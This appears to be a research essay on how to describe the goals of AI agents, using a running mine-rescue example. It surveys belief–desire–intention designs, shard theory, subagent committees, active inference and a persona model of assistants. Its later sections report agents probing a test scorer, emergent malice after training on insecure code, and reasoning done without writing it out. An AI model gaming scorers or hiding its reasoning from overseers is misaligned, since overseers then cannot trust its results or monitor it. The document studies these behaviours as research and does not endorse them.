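Intentions are more constrained than desires. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that it is irrational to intend two things that one knows to be incompatible, but not to desire both. Rescuers who have enough sandbags to block only one of two shafts may wish they could block both, but they can't sensibly intend to block A and also intend to block B. Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, add that people can intend only what they think they might control. A football fan watching on television can want a team to win but can't intend it.

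An intention also differs from a goal set or a ranking of outcomes. Two people with the same goal set, "have the book", may have decided to buy it from different shops. Choosing between two equally good credit cards doesn't change a person's ranking, but it does change what they do next, such as checking that the chosen card is in their wallet.

### Belief–desire–intention software

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, use an air traffic management system then being tested at Sydney airport to explain why a program might need to store intentions. The system predicts when aircraft will arrive, works out the best landing order and tells pilots to change speed or take a longer path. The wind may change during the calculation or while the pilots are following the instructions. A system based on decision theory would recalculate after every change, which may take too long. A conventional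 program would run to the end regardless of changes. Rao and Georgeff instead have the system store its chosen course of action and reconsider it only after potentially significant changes. The system therefore stores beliefs about its surroundings, desires (its objectives and their priorities) and intentions (the chosen course of action). *Planning Agents* names PRS, from 1987, as the first working system of this type.

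In Bratman and colleagues' design, one part of the program proposes ways to fill in existing plans, and another proposes options when circumstances change. A quick filter discards options that conflict with current plans, and the program weighs the rest. A "filter override" lets conflicting options through if they look important enough.

Their example is a repair robot that plans to replace the tube in a faulty computer display. If it finds that someone has just turned the contrast down, it should reconsider. If it finds that the old tube can be repaired, reconsidering may be a mistake even if repair is slightly better. If comparing the two options takes ten minutes and repair saves five, the robot would have done better to replace the tube without thinking about it. No override can avoid every such mistake, because the robot would have to know the result of its deliberation before deliberating.

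Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. In the basic case, the agent keeps the goal until it believes it has achieved it or can't achieve it. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of agent, which we can illustrate with rescuers trying to telephone someone who knows where the miners are:

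- A blindly committed agent refuses to accept beliefs that conflict with its commitment, so it keeps dialling after the line has gone dead.
- A single-minded agent stops once it believes that it can't find out.
- An open-minded agent also stops if it no longer wants the answer, for instance because a pump has arrived that can keep both shafts dry.

A single-minded agent might keep telephoning after the pump arrived because it could still get an answer. An agent that counts survivors would stop because the answer could no longer save anyone. A program can avoid the first agent's mistake by storing the reason for each intention with it.

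### Intentions as limits on possible futures

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) represents each way the world might be as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. For example, rescuers who don't know whether miners are in shaft A or shaft B have one tree for each possibility. Their intentions select some of the branches, and the rescuers intend whatever is true on every selected branch.

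This definition could imply that an agent intends every unwanted side effect. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by letting the selection include a world that the agent doesn't believe possible. A patient who is sure that a filling will hurt can then intend the filling without intending the pain, because the selection includes a world where the filling is painless.

Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, criticises Rao and Georgeff's formalism for revealing little about how intentions relate to plans or to information about the state of the world. Werner instead treats an intention as a partial strategy. A full strategy specifies what to do in every information state, while a partial one only excludes some actions. Let σ(i) be the set of actions that the plan still allows when the agent has information i. The allowed futures are then those in which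 every action satisfies

action taken with information i ∈ σ(i).

Adding an intention removes some of these futures. A policy without random choices is the extreme case, with exactly one action left in each set.

The rescuers' plan might be "find out which shaft and block it; if that fails, block neither":

| What the rescuers know | What the plan allows |
|---|---|
| Location unknown, time left | telephone the foreman or listen at the shafts |
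| The miners are in A | block A |
| The miners are in B | block B |
| Location unknown, no time left | leave both shafts open |

The plan excludes guessing and leaves the method of search open. If the rescuers' information is correct, nine or ten miners survive in every future the plan allows. The plan covers both the hedge and the informed choice, which no goal set could do. However, it only lists these choices, whereas a utility function that counts survivors explains why they are sensible.

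### When the rescuers reconsider

The two descriptions make different predictions when something unexpected happens. Suppose the search has failed and the rescuers have decided to leave both shafts open. Then they find a helmet that raises the probability that the miners are in shaft A to 0.92. Blocking A would now save 9.2 miners on average, so an agent that constantly recalculates would block it. Rescuers committed to their plan might never do the calculation, because blocking A conflicts with it.

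Their behaviour depends on what triggers the override. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes a rule that Pollack and Ringuette tested in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes and new holes keep appearing. The agent reconsiders when

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v,

where v is a fixed threshold. If the rescuers applied this rule to expected survivors with v = 0.5, they would reconsider only when the probability of A exceeded 0.95. Cariani objects that comparing the overall value of two options is already most of the work of deliberating. Cariani's alternative is to reconsider when a conflicting option looks good enough in some respect that the agent can check at almost no cost. The rescuers might reconsider only if someone reports having seen the miners.

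With that override, the predictions are:

| New development | Agent that recalculates expected survivors | Committed rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| A helmet raises the probability of A to 0.92 | blocks A | leave both open |
| A witness makes A 95% likely | blocks A | reconsider, then block A |
| A witness makes A 85% likely | leaves both open | reconsider, then leave both open |
| They learn that blocking A will save nine wherever the miners are, and that leaving both open will save all or none | blocks A | leave both open |

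The last row shows the danger of a badly chosen override, since the rescuers' fallback plan has become a gamble. Cariani also reports simulations by Kinny and Georgeff in which the best amount of commitment depended on how fast the surroundings changed. Agents that never reconsidered until they had finished did better in a slowly changing Tileworld, because they wasted no time, while agents that reconsidered at every step did best in a very fast-changing one.

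### Intending under uncertainty

Rescuers may also act on a plan that they doubt will work. *Uncertainty and Intention* (Lennertz, 2023) examines what people intend when they say "I will probably go to the store today". The philosopher Richard Holton has proposed that people have partial intentions, which relate to full intentions as partial beliefs relate to full beliefs. Someone with partial intentions settles on a few plans out of many. On this view, rescuers who telephone the foreman and also send someone to listen at the shafts, expecting only one method to work, partially intend to find out by each method.

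The other possibility is that the speaker fully intends to go but isn't confident of managing it. Either way, if they need their car for the trip, it would be odd for them to lend it out for the whole day. Lennertz doesn't choose between the two accounts but notes that the comparison with belief is imperfect. A person can be 75% confident of going, but it is unclear what a 0.75 intention would be. And someone who says "It is improbable that I will go" doesn't seem to express a weak intention to go.

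"If the miners are in A, block A" is a conditional intention, which guides planning for a contingency. If the miners turn out to be in B, the rescuers have neither carried out this intention nor failed to. So an observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the rescuers will block A shouldn't conclude that they half intend to block it.

Beddor and Goldstein start from the question the agent is trying to settle, which they represent as a set of mutually exclusive options. An agent intends p if p is true in every possibility that fits its intentions and p corresponds to one of the options or a combination of them. In their example, Carol intends to get drunk, knows she must first buy alcohol and is sure she will have a hangover. She intends to buy the alcohol, because a rational agent's question has to include the necessary means to whatever it is considering. She doesn't intend the hangover,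 because her question doesn't have to include side effects.

Beddor and Goldstein suggest building Carol's question only from acts that she believes will help satisfy her desires overall. This would exclude the hangover even if she thinks about it.

When the search has failed, the rescuers' options are to block A, block B or block neither. "The lowest miner drowns" would be true if they blocked neither, but also if they blocked the wrong shaft. This outcome doesn't match any combination of options, so they don't intend it. This is a better answer than the intention-quotient gave. "Exactly one miner drowns" is harder, because the rescuers believe it will happen if and only if they block neither. To avoid counting it as intended, the theory has to consider some possibilities the rescuers have ruled out, such as a smaller flood that drowns nobody. Beddor and Goldstein leave open how wide this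 range should be.

### Goals with memory

A designer can also put order and information into the goal itself. Temporal logic does this with operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". Rao and Georgeff's version also distinguishes what is "optional", meaning true on at least one future path, from what is "inevitable", meaning true on all of them. This makes it possible to write Skalse and Abate's instruction about being able to return to the start:

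inevitable always (optional eventually at-start).

For the rescuers, let "no-answer" mean that time has run out before anyone has told them where the miners are. An information-sensitive instruction is then:

search until (told-A or told-B or no-answer)
and always (if told-A, next block-A)
and always (if told-B, next block-B)
and always (if no-answer, next leave-both-open).

The instruction depends on what the rescuers have been told, not on where the miners are, so it requires them to act on any tip, however unreliable. An agent that maximizes the expected number of survivors would ignore an informant who is right only 85% of the time. The designer could fix this by replacing "told-A" with "at least 90% sure of A".

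A reward machine turns such an instruction into rewards. It has finitely many memory states and moves between them when events such as "told-A" occur. Each memory state has its own reward function, so blocking A can earn a reward after "told-A" and nothing before. Suppose the machine gives 1 for the correct final action in each case and nothing to an agent that stops searching early. The agent still has no reason to search well, because it can keep dialling a dead line, then leave both shafts open and earn 1. Giving 10 for blocking the right shaft and 9 for leaving both open solves this, but those rewards are just the number of survivors in each case.

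Davidson and colleagues (2025) go further and represent goals as programs that produce rewards. Abel and Ho see this as consistent with Sutton's reward hypothesis, but with a more structured representation of the goal. A program can also keep a count with no upper limit, which a reward machine cannot do because it has only finitely many memory states. For example, no reward machine could represent the goal "Return as many sandbags as you borrowed" if there were no limit on the number borrowed.

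### What the extra expressiveness costs

Abel and Ho list temporal logic among the goal languages that work with dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. But the planner has to consider every combination of a world state and a memory state, and there can be n × m of these for n world states and m memory states. A machine that tracks which of k errands an agent has done, when they can be done in any order, needs 2ᵏ memory states, which is 1,024 for ten errands and more than a million for twenty.

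*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) gives the example of a honey badger that must bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to open a door on the way and drink often enough to survive. On a map of 400 squares with ten levels of thirst, the three items give 400 × 10 × 2³ = 32,000 combinations, and ten items would give about 4.1 million.

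Ringstrom and Schrater propose to plan without rewards. For each subgoal, their method computes a policy and a record of where and when that policy is likely to succeed or fail. The agent can then chain these records together and reuse them when the task changes. If g(x, a) is the probability that action a achieves the goal in state x, and c(x, a) is the probability that it breaks no constraint, the best chance of success κ satisfies

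κ(x) = max over a of [ g(x, a)c(x, a) + (1 − g(x, a))c(x, a) × Σ P(x′ | x, a)κ(x′) ].

Among equally promising actions, the agent takes the one that finishes soonest. This makes large problems more manageable, but it brings back the weakness of goal sets, because only speed makes one success better than another.

### Whether a utility function lies behind every plan

The main objection to describing agents by their plans is that a plan is only a means to an end. A utility function that counts survivors explains the rescuers' whole plan, from the search to the hedge. A formal version of the objection draws on work by Simari and Parsons, cited by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, that translates the intentions of belief–desire–intention agents into policies for Markov decision processes, and any policy maximises some utility function. Some philosophers likewise hold that an intention is just a combination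 of beliefs and desires.

The usual reply is that real agents can't work out everything their utility function implies. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that realistic agents should choose actions by choosing plans, and can't aim to find the best possible plan. A utility function ranks outcomes, but it doesn't specify when the agent should stop calculating or which options it should ignore.

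A defender of utility functions can count the time spent thinking against the value of each outcome. The agent should then reconsider only when thinking again is worth the time. But it has to estimate this before it has done the thinking, and the estimate also takes time. Cariani discusses a Tileworld agent designed this way. It compares its distance from the hole it is heading for with a rough figure based on its average distance from the rest of the board and the number of new holes. In Cariani's view, the agent is just responding to convenient cues, and calling this a calculation of expected value adds little.

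A limited agent therefore eventually has to follow some rule without first calculating whether the rule is worth following. Its designer can still choose the rule that produces the best results on average. A utility function then explains why the agent has its commitments, but the agent doesn't use that function to decide whether to keep them. *Thinking before Acting* (Roy, 2008) describes the philosophical view behind this reply, on which intentions are inputs to deliberation, alongside preferences and information, as well as results of it.

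This reply is weaker when calculation takes little compute. The miners problem has three actions and two possible locations, so a computer could recalculate after every clue. Cariani accepts that a separate filter is unnecessary in such cases, but expects it to matter in open-ended tasks such as finishing a half-written script or deciding when to change the subject of a conversation. Cariani also thinks that designers needn't settle whether intentions are made of beliefs and desires, since intentions function differently from beliefs and desires in the program either way.

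### Looking for commitments in a learned agent

Persistence alone is weak evidence of commitment. An agent may keep to a plan because switching would take time or effort, because it hasn't noticed new evidence, or out of habit, as when a rat keeps running to where the water used to be.

A better experiment would use two copies of the agent. The first finds the helmet before making any decision. The second decides to leave both shafts open and then finds the helmet. Both copies have the same time, actions and evidence when they make their final choice. If they care only about the number of survivors and calculate correctly, both should block A. If only the second leaves the shafts open, its earlier decision has affected its choice. Stronger evidence, such as an eyewitness report, should then make it reconsider. If it never does, habit or inattention is a more likely explanation.

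A utility function that rewards consistency could also fit this result. The experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by varying how much time the agent has to think. An agent that uses commitments to save effort should reconsider more readily when it has time to spare, whereas one that values consistency for its own sake has no reason to.

Cano Córdoba suggests that an agent shows commitment to a goal when its intention-quotient for that goal stays high from some point on and falls only when the agent believes it has achieved the goal or no longer can. This would distinguish commitment from blind repetition. However, investigators using this method infer the agent's beliefs from the highest and lowest probabilities of success in their own model, so they could mistake an agent with false beliefs for an uncommitted one.

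Researchers can look for more direct evidence inside a network. When they edited the plans stored in Sokoban networks, the networks' later moves changed, which shows that a stored plan can guide action. To show commitment in Bratman's sense, researchers would also need evidence that the plan limits further deliberation. For example, the network might evaluate a rival route when it has no plan, skip that evaluation once it has one, and resume it if the plan is erased.

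A language model's plan may be part of the text it reads before each step. An experimenter could replace "we will leave both shafts open" with "we will block A" in the model's earlier reasoning, without changing the evidence. If the model's later actions changed to match, the written decision would be influencing them. But the model might be treating the sentence as good advice, so the experimenter should also present the same sentence as another agent's decision. If the model followed that just as closely, the result would be evidence of deference rather than commitment to its own plan.

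## Descriptions without a single ranking of outcomes

An agent that sticks to its plans can still have a single ranking of all outcomes and return to it whenever it reconsiders. Some researchers doubt that learned agents have such a ranking. They propose describing these agents instead in terms of many separate motives, a committee, a set of limits, a prediction, or a cast of characters.

### Motives that contexts trigger

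In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, an account of how learning from reward builds values. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, recounts their example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around to find one, then to work out where one might be. Other rewards build other habits, and the child develops what Pope and Turner call "sets of contextually activated heuristics", or shards. A shard gains influence when reward follows the actions it prompts, and it has most influence in situations like those in which it formed. Shards share one picture of the world, so they are not separate minds. Some involve planning, as when a shopper avoids the sweets aisle because seeing sweets would trigger a desire that the shopper's other motives oppose.

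On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), Pope contrasts desires of this kind with the pursuit of one coherent utility function. The theory is informal, but a simple sum shows the difference. If motive i gives action a the score vᵢ(a) and has weight wᵢ(c) in context c, the agent takes the action with the highest total:

Σ wᵢ(c) × vᵢ(a).

If the weights on an agent's motives are constant, their weighted sum is an ordinary utility function. Suppose the rescuers at the mine have two motives. One is to save miners, scored by the expected number of survivors, with a weight of 1. The other is to commit to a single answer, which scores 1 if they do so and has a weight of w. When they don't know where the miners are, leaving both shafts open scores 9 and blocking one scores 5 + w. If w is 1, blocking one scores only 6, so they leave both open.

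The same people now face a choice in a hospital, where ten patients either all have disease A or all have disease B. One drug cures A, another cures B, and a third saves nine patients in either case. If earlier rewards for firm diagnoses have raised w to 6 in hospitals, treating only one disease scores 11, so they gamble. The probabilities and the numbers of survivors are the same as in the mine, so an agent with fixed weights would make the same choice in both places.

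The maze network fits this picture because its choice between the cheese and the corner depended on the layout of the maze. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) makes a remark about Claude, a much larger system, that also fits. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Shard theory would predict this if training strengthens only the motives that are active at the time. But a model with one set of values could show the same pattern if it failed to recognise that a new situation called for them.

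The main objection is that the theory ties learning too closely to particular situations. ErisApprentice argues that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences that may spread a value beyond the situation in which someone learned it. Experiments with rats raise a related problem. A rat that is short of salt will approach a signal for extremely salty water, even if it has only ever found such water unpleasant. No reward had strengthened that approach, so the rat's bodily state must have changed the signal's value directly. Defenders can add more shards to cover such cases, but a theory that adds a shard for every surprising choice predicts no more than the twitching creature's utility function did. To make useful predictions, they have to work out from the training history which contexts will trigger which motives.

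### A committee whose members can veto

Other researchers describe a single agent as a group of sub-agents, each with its own utility function. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell, recounts an argument for this view that Wentworth made four years earlier and now rejects. In his example, an agent keeps an anchovy pizza when it has one, keeps a mushroom pizza when it has one, and never trades either for the other. Nobody can take money from this agent through a cycle of trades. Its preferences are incomplete, but a committee of sub-agents can represent them if it accepts a trade only when every member agrees. Wentworth argued that some such committee can represent any agent that nobody can exploit in this way.

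Suppose both shafts are open, and the rescuers' committee has one member who is sure the miners are in A and another who is sure they are in B. The first wants to block A, expecting this to save ten miners instead of nine, but the second expects it to drown them all and vetoes it. The first vetoes blocking B for the same reason. The committee therefore hedges by leaving both shafts open, even though each member is certain where the miners are. Once both learn that the miners are in A, they agree to block it.

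The committee's choice depends on where it starts. If sandbags already block A when the rescuers arrive, the second member wants to remove them. The first objects because opening the shaft would lower the number saved from ten to nine, so the sandbags stay. Rescuers who maximized expected survivors and thought the shafts equally likely would remove them, because doing so raises the expected number from five to nine. An observer can test for a committee by changing the starting point while keeping the evidence and available actions the same. For this test, the sandbags must be easy to move, because a preference for avoiding effort would have a similar effect.

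Financial markets are the clearest real case of a system without a single ranking of outcomes. Even if every trader has a utility function, a market's response to an offer also depends on how wealth has come to be divided among the traders, which cannot be worked out from prices alone. The evidence from trained networks is weaker. Mini and colleagues could separately adjust the maze network's tendencies to seek the cheese and the corner, but having two competing tendencies does not make the network a committee whose members can each veto a choice.

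The main objection is the one that changed Wentworth's mind. Two people who have to share a pizza, John and David, assign these utilities to three toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They would do better with a contract in which each sometimes gives up his veto.

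Suppose John and David get one swap offer on each of 90 evenings. On 30 evenings they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 60 they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John agrees never to veto the swap to anchovy. When they sign the agreement, they flip a coin to decide whether David gives up his right to veto the swap to pepperoni. On average, 30 evenings change from mushroom to anchovy and 30 from anchovy to pepperoni, so the expected number of anchovy evenings stays at 60 and pepperoni replaces mushroom on 30 evenings. John's expected total rises from 120 to 150 and David's from 210 to 240.

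Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee can always gain in this way when it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. If no such gap remains in its preferences, a utility function describes the committee. Committees that can make binding contracts should therefore become single utility maximisers, though two identical committees may get different utility functions, depending on how the coin lands.

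They offer this as an intuitive argument, not a full proof. The argument assumes that the members expect the same offers and can bind themselves to a contract. The two members at the mine disagree about the facts, so they may find no contract that both like, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help. Training could also complete an agent's preferences without any contract, but it would push toward this only where the missed improvements lower the reward.

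### Drives that set limits

Both members of the pizza committee always want a higher number, but the body's drives seem to work differently, since an animal needs enough water but gains nothing from ever more of it. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe even a bacterium as having several drives, which move it toward nutrients and regulate its water balance, temperature and acidity. They accept that a single reward can combine several drives, and that a designer can add the context to the state if the importance of each drive depends on it. But they claim that a drive acts as a minimum condition to satisfy, not a quantity to maximise.

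One example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its average risk of death within a limit. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food a day with a 2% risk of death, hiding brings no food and no risk, and the limit is 1%. The best policy is to forage on half of the days, chosen at random, for an average of 5 units a day.

No fixed weighting of risk against food makes this policy strictly best. If each percentage point of risk is as bad as losing less than 5 units of food, the animal should forage every day, and if it is worse than that, the animal should always hide. At exactly 5, foraging daily, hiding and mixing the two are equally good.

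The rescuers might likewise want to save as many miners as possible while keeping the chance of losing all ten at 5% or below. If they have no idea where the miners are, they leave both shafts open, because blocking either one carries a 50% chance of losing everyone. If they know which shaft the miners are in, they block it. If they are 92% sure the miners are in shaft A, blocking it saves 9.2 miners on average but carries an 8% chance of losing them all. The best policy within the limit is to block A with probability 0.625 and otherwise leave both shafts open. This saves 9.125 miners on average, with a 5% chance of losing everyone. An agent that maximized the average number of survivors would block A. One with a stronger aversion to losing everyone might leave both shafts open, but no fixed utility function would rank the random policy above both of the others.

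Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons, which many accounts treat as carrying a single reward signal, respond to errors in predicting different features. They also cite experiments in which artificial agents with several competing "selves" outperformed agents with one reward in complex, changing environments. These findings support the idea of several drives, but they don't show that the drives act as limits, because a brain could keep its signals separate and still add them up before it acts.

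The argument from biology also has a gap, because an animal dies when its body actually crosses a physiological limit, whereas the foraging example depends on a limit on average risk. A utility function that assigns 0 to death and a higher number to each well-fed survival can represent the first kind of limit without violating any axiom. To show that an animal has the second kind, an experimenter would need to find that it strictly prefers a random mixture to every option in it, as the rescuers do at 92%.

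Hamidi and Deacon also argue that an organism's most basic goal, to survive and replicate, provides no complete ranking, because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank against each other. But grass and grasshoppers are different organisms, not two options open to one agent. And if "viable or not" is the only standard, it does rank every pair of outcomes, as crudely as a goal set does.

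Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, takes a similar view of goals from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who saw achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. Heylighen argues that no physical machine could compute a complete utility function, because there are too many possible combinations of these variables. He also thinks that language models have no drives of this kind, because they don't have to keep themselves alive and they take their goals from users' prompts. The Hugging Face incident fits poorly with the claim that their goals come from prompts, since no prompt had asked the agents to investigate the scorer.

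### Acting to make predictions come true

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed active inference, a theory on which an agent acts so that its observations match its predictions. For example, a person predicts a body temperature near 37 degrees and puts on a coat in the cold, which helps to make the prediction true. The agent has a model of how hidden states produce observations, and a second distribution C that gives high probability to the observations it "expects" in this special sense. It chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy:

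G(a) = − E[ln C(o)] − ( H(b) − E[H(b′)] ).

Here o is the next observation, b is the agent's belief about the hidden state before that observation, b′ is its belief afterwards, and H is entropy, measured with natural logarithms. The first term is low when the agent is likely to observe what it prefers. The bracket is the expected reduction in uncertainty, so subtracting it rewards the agent for gaining information. Expected free energy is therefore a kind of reward on belief states.

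To apply it to the mine, let ln C equal k times the number of survivors, plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the rescuers learn only how many miners survive. Blocking A then reveals where the miners were, because either ten survive or none do, and this information adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score. Leaving both shafts open saves nine in either case and reveals nothing. With k = 1, leaving them open scores 9 and blocking A scores 5 + 0.69, so the rescuers leave them open. With k = 0.1, the scores are 0.9 and 0.5 + 0.69, so the rescuers block A, risking ten lives partly to find out where the miners were.

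Multiplying every utility by 0.1 would never change the choice of an expected-utility maximiser. It can change the choice in active inference, because the scaling factor k sets how much survivors count relative to information. The theory also predicts that rescuers who have run out of sandbags will still give something up to learn where the miners are, even though they can't use the answer. With k = 1, they would give up as much as the equivalent of 0.69 of a miner.

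If all available actions are equally informative, the second term does not affect the choice, and the agent maximises expected reward, with ln C as the reward. The two approaches also converge as k grows, because the differences in reward increase without limit while the bonus for information can never exceed ln n for n hidden states. In the mine, the bonus is at most 0.69, and the advantage of leaving both shafts open is 4k.

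Planning further ahead causes a separate problem. Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues proved in 2023 that, as preferences become very strong, the usual form of active inference can choose the reward-maximising action when planning one step ahead, but not in general when planning further. A recursive form can do so over any finite number of steps. The usual form scores fixed sequences of actions, such as "telephone the foreman, then leave both shafts open", so it omits the benefit of choosing a shaft after hearing the answer, which is worth one miner. It counts only the bonus, so an agent using it would give up at most 0.69 of a miner for the call with k = 1, and 1.39 with k = 0.5. The recursive form includes what the agent would do after each possible answer, and the most the agent would give up approaches one miner as k grows.

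Cooper and Velasquez built their agent to use expected free energy, so its results don't show that other learned agents compute it.

A more basic objection is that C is a utility function under another name. The rescuers must estimate that blocking A will save five miners on average while "predicting" that ten will survive, so the theory needs one distribution for what will happen and another for what the agent wants. Exponentiating any utility function on a finite set of observations and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives a distribution of the second kind. The theory is still distinctive in holding that preferences and information trade off at a fixed rate, which an experimenter can measure by offering the agent answers it cannot use.

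### Goals that belong to a character

Language models also learn to predict, but in their first stage of training they predict text that they can't influence, so training doesn't reward them for making it more predictable. Much of that text is about people with goals. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to represent what each of them wants, but it doesn't need to want the job.

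Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. In one of their examples, a guessing game, the model says it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. The model only had to give answers that someone who had chosen an object might give, without choosing one itself. Similarly, it may not have settled on the goals it appears to have.

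Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop this idea into an account of AI assistants. During the first stage of training, a model learns to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and the goals and preferences that users encounter belong mainly to that character. On a strict version of the view, each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is:

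P(character | reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character).

Evidence within a conversation should work the same way. Suppose a model that has to choose for the rescuers assigns an 80% probability to a careful character, who gambles 10% of the time, and 20% to a reckless one, who gambles 90% of the time. Its first decision has a 26% chance of being a gamble. If it does gamble, the probability of the reckless character rises to 69%, and the chance of a second gamble in the same conversation rises to 65%. Under a fixed utility function with independent random errors, the chance would be 26% both times. In a new conversation, the chance that the model's first decision is a gamble should return to 26%.

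The best evidence for the view comes from cases where training had surprisingly broad effects. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people. This fits the view because a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, because doing what someone asks is not a sign of malice. In GPT-4o, an internal pattern that controlled this kind of misbehaviour was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* similarly reports patterns of activity that control a model's character traits, though it calls the shaping of those traits "more of an art than a science".

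These broad effects seem to conflict with Lindsey's remark about narrow ones. Both could be true if training has broad effects only when the trained behaviour implies a different kind of person, rather than just a rule for one kind of situation. This is a guess, but developers could test it by training a model on the same behaviour with and without a reason that reveals something about the model's character.

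Under the persona view, the Assistant might still have a utility function, and a character that judges outcomes by the number of survivors would solve the miners problem as before. But a utility function fitted to one character may not predict the same model's choices when it plays another. Mazeika and colleagues found very different fitted utilities when they told a model to answer as different politicians.

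### Whether the system could acquire goals of its own

The main objection is that some goals may belong to the system that plays the characters. In a test by Marks and colleagues, a user proposes to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will solve a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and if it lands tails, the model will help poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model must continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it systematically favoured the result that led to its preferred task. Before its later training, the same model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

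The model was predicting the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected the coin. Later training had evidently caused those preferences to influence text outside the Assistant's own lines. This doesn't show that the system has a separate set of goals, because the preferences were still the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues find that in most text outside a conversation, the trained models behave much like models without the later training. For example, when given a request for a poem about cats with no conversation around it, one model continued the request as part of a computer file.

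A system could also pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose developers train a model to keep users talking, and it learns to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention. Each character might want only to be funny or kind, while the mechanism that chooses between them works toward longer conversations. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple at first, with a goal that is easy to guess from the training. On a more worrying view, the system could have complex goals of its own and stop playing any character when it had the chance.

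Further reinforcement learning makes both possibilities more plausible. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so training by reward can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to copy. The more of this training a language model receives, the less it may depend on the characters it learned from text. Marks and colleagues argue, however, that training tends to reuse what a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. A model that can already simulate a helpful expert needs only small changes to behave like one. Their account did not seem to them to predict behaviour less well during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training, but they think it could become much less useful in future.

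The Hugging Face incident is relevant to both sides. Training had reinforced the probing of test environments, which suggests that this tendency came from reward. ChatGPT's instructions and software had a restraining effect, as one would expect if they called up a more scrupulous character.

Researchers could test this directly by giving one model an impossible task while it plays several characters, some honest and some not, and checking which characters try to influence the scorer. If only the dishonest characters did, the goal would belong to the character. If all of them did, including characters who would never cheat in any story, the system would probably have a goal that came from its training. The model's written reasoning might not show which is true, because it may give only the character's reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models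 at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers would also need to examine the model's internal activity.
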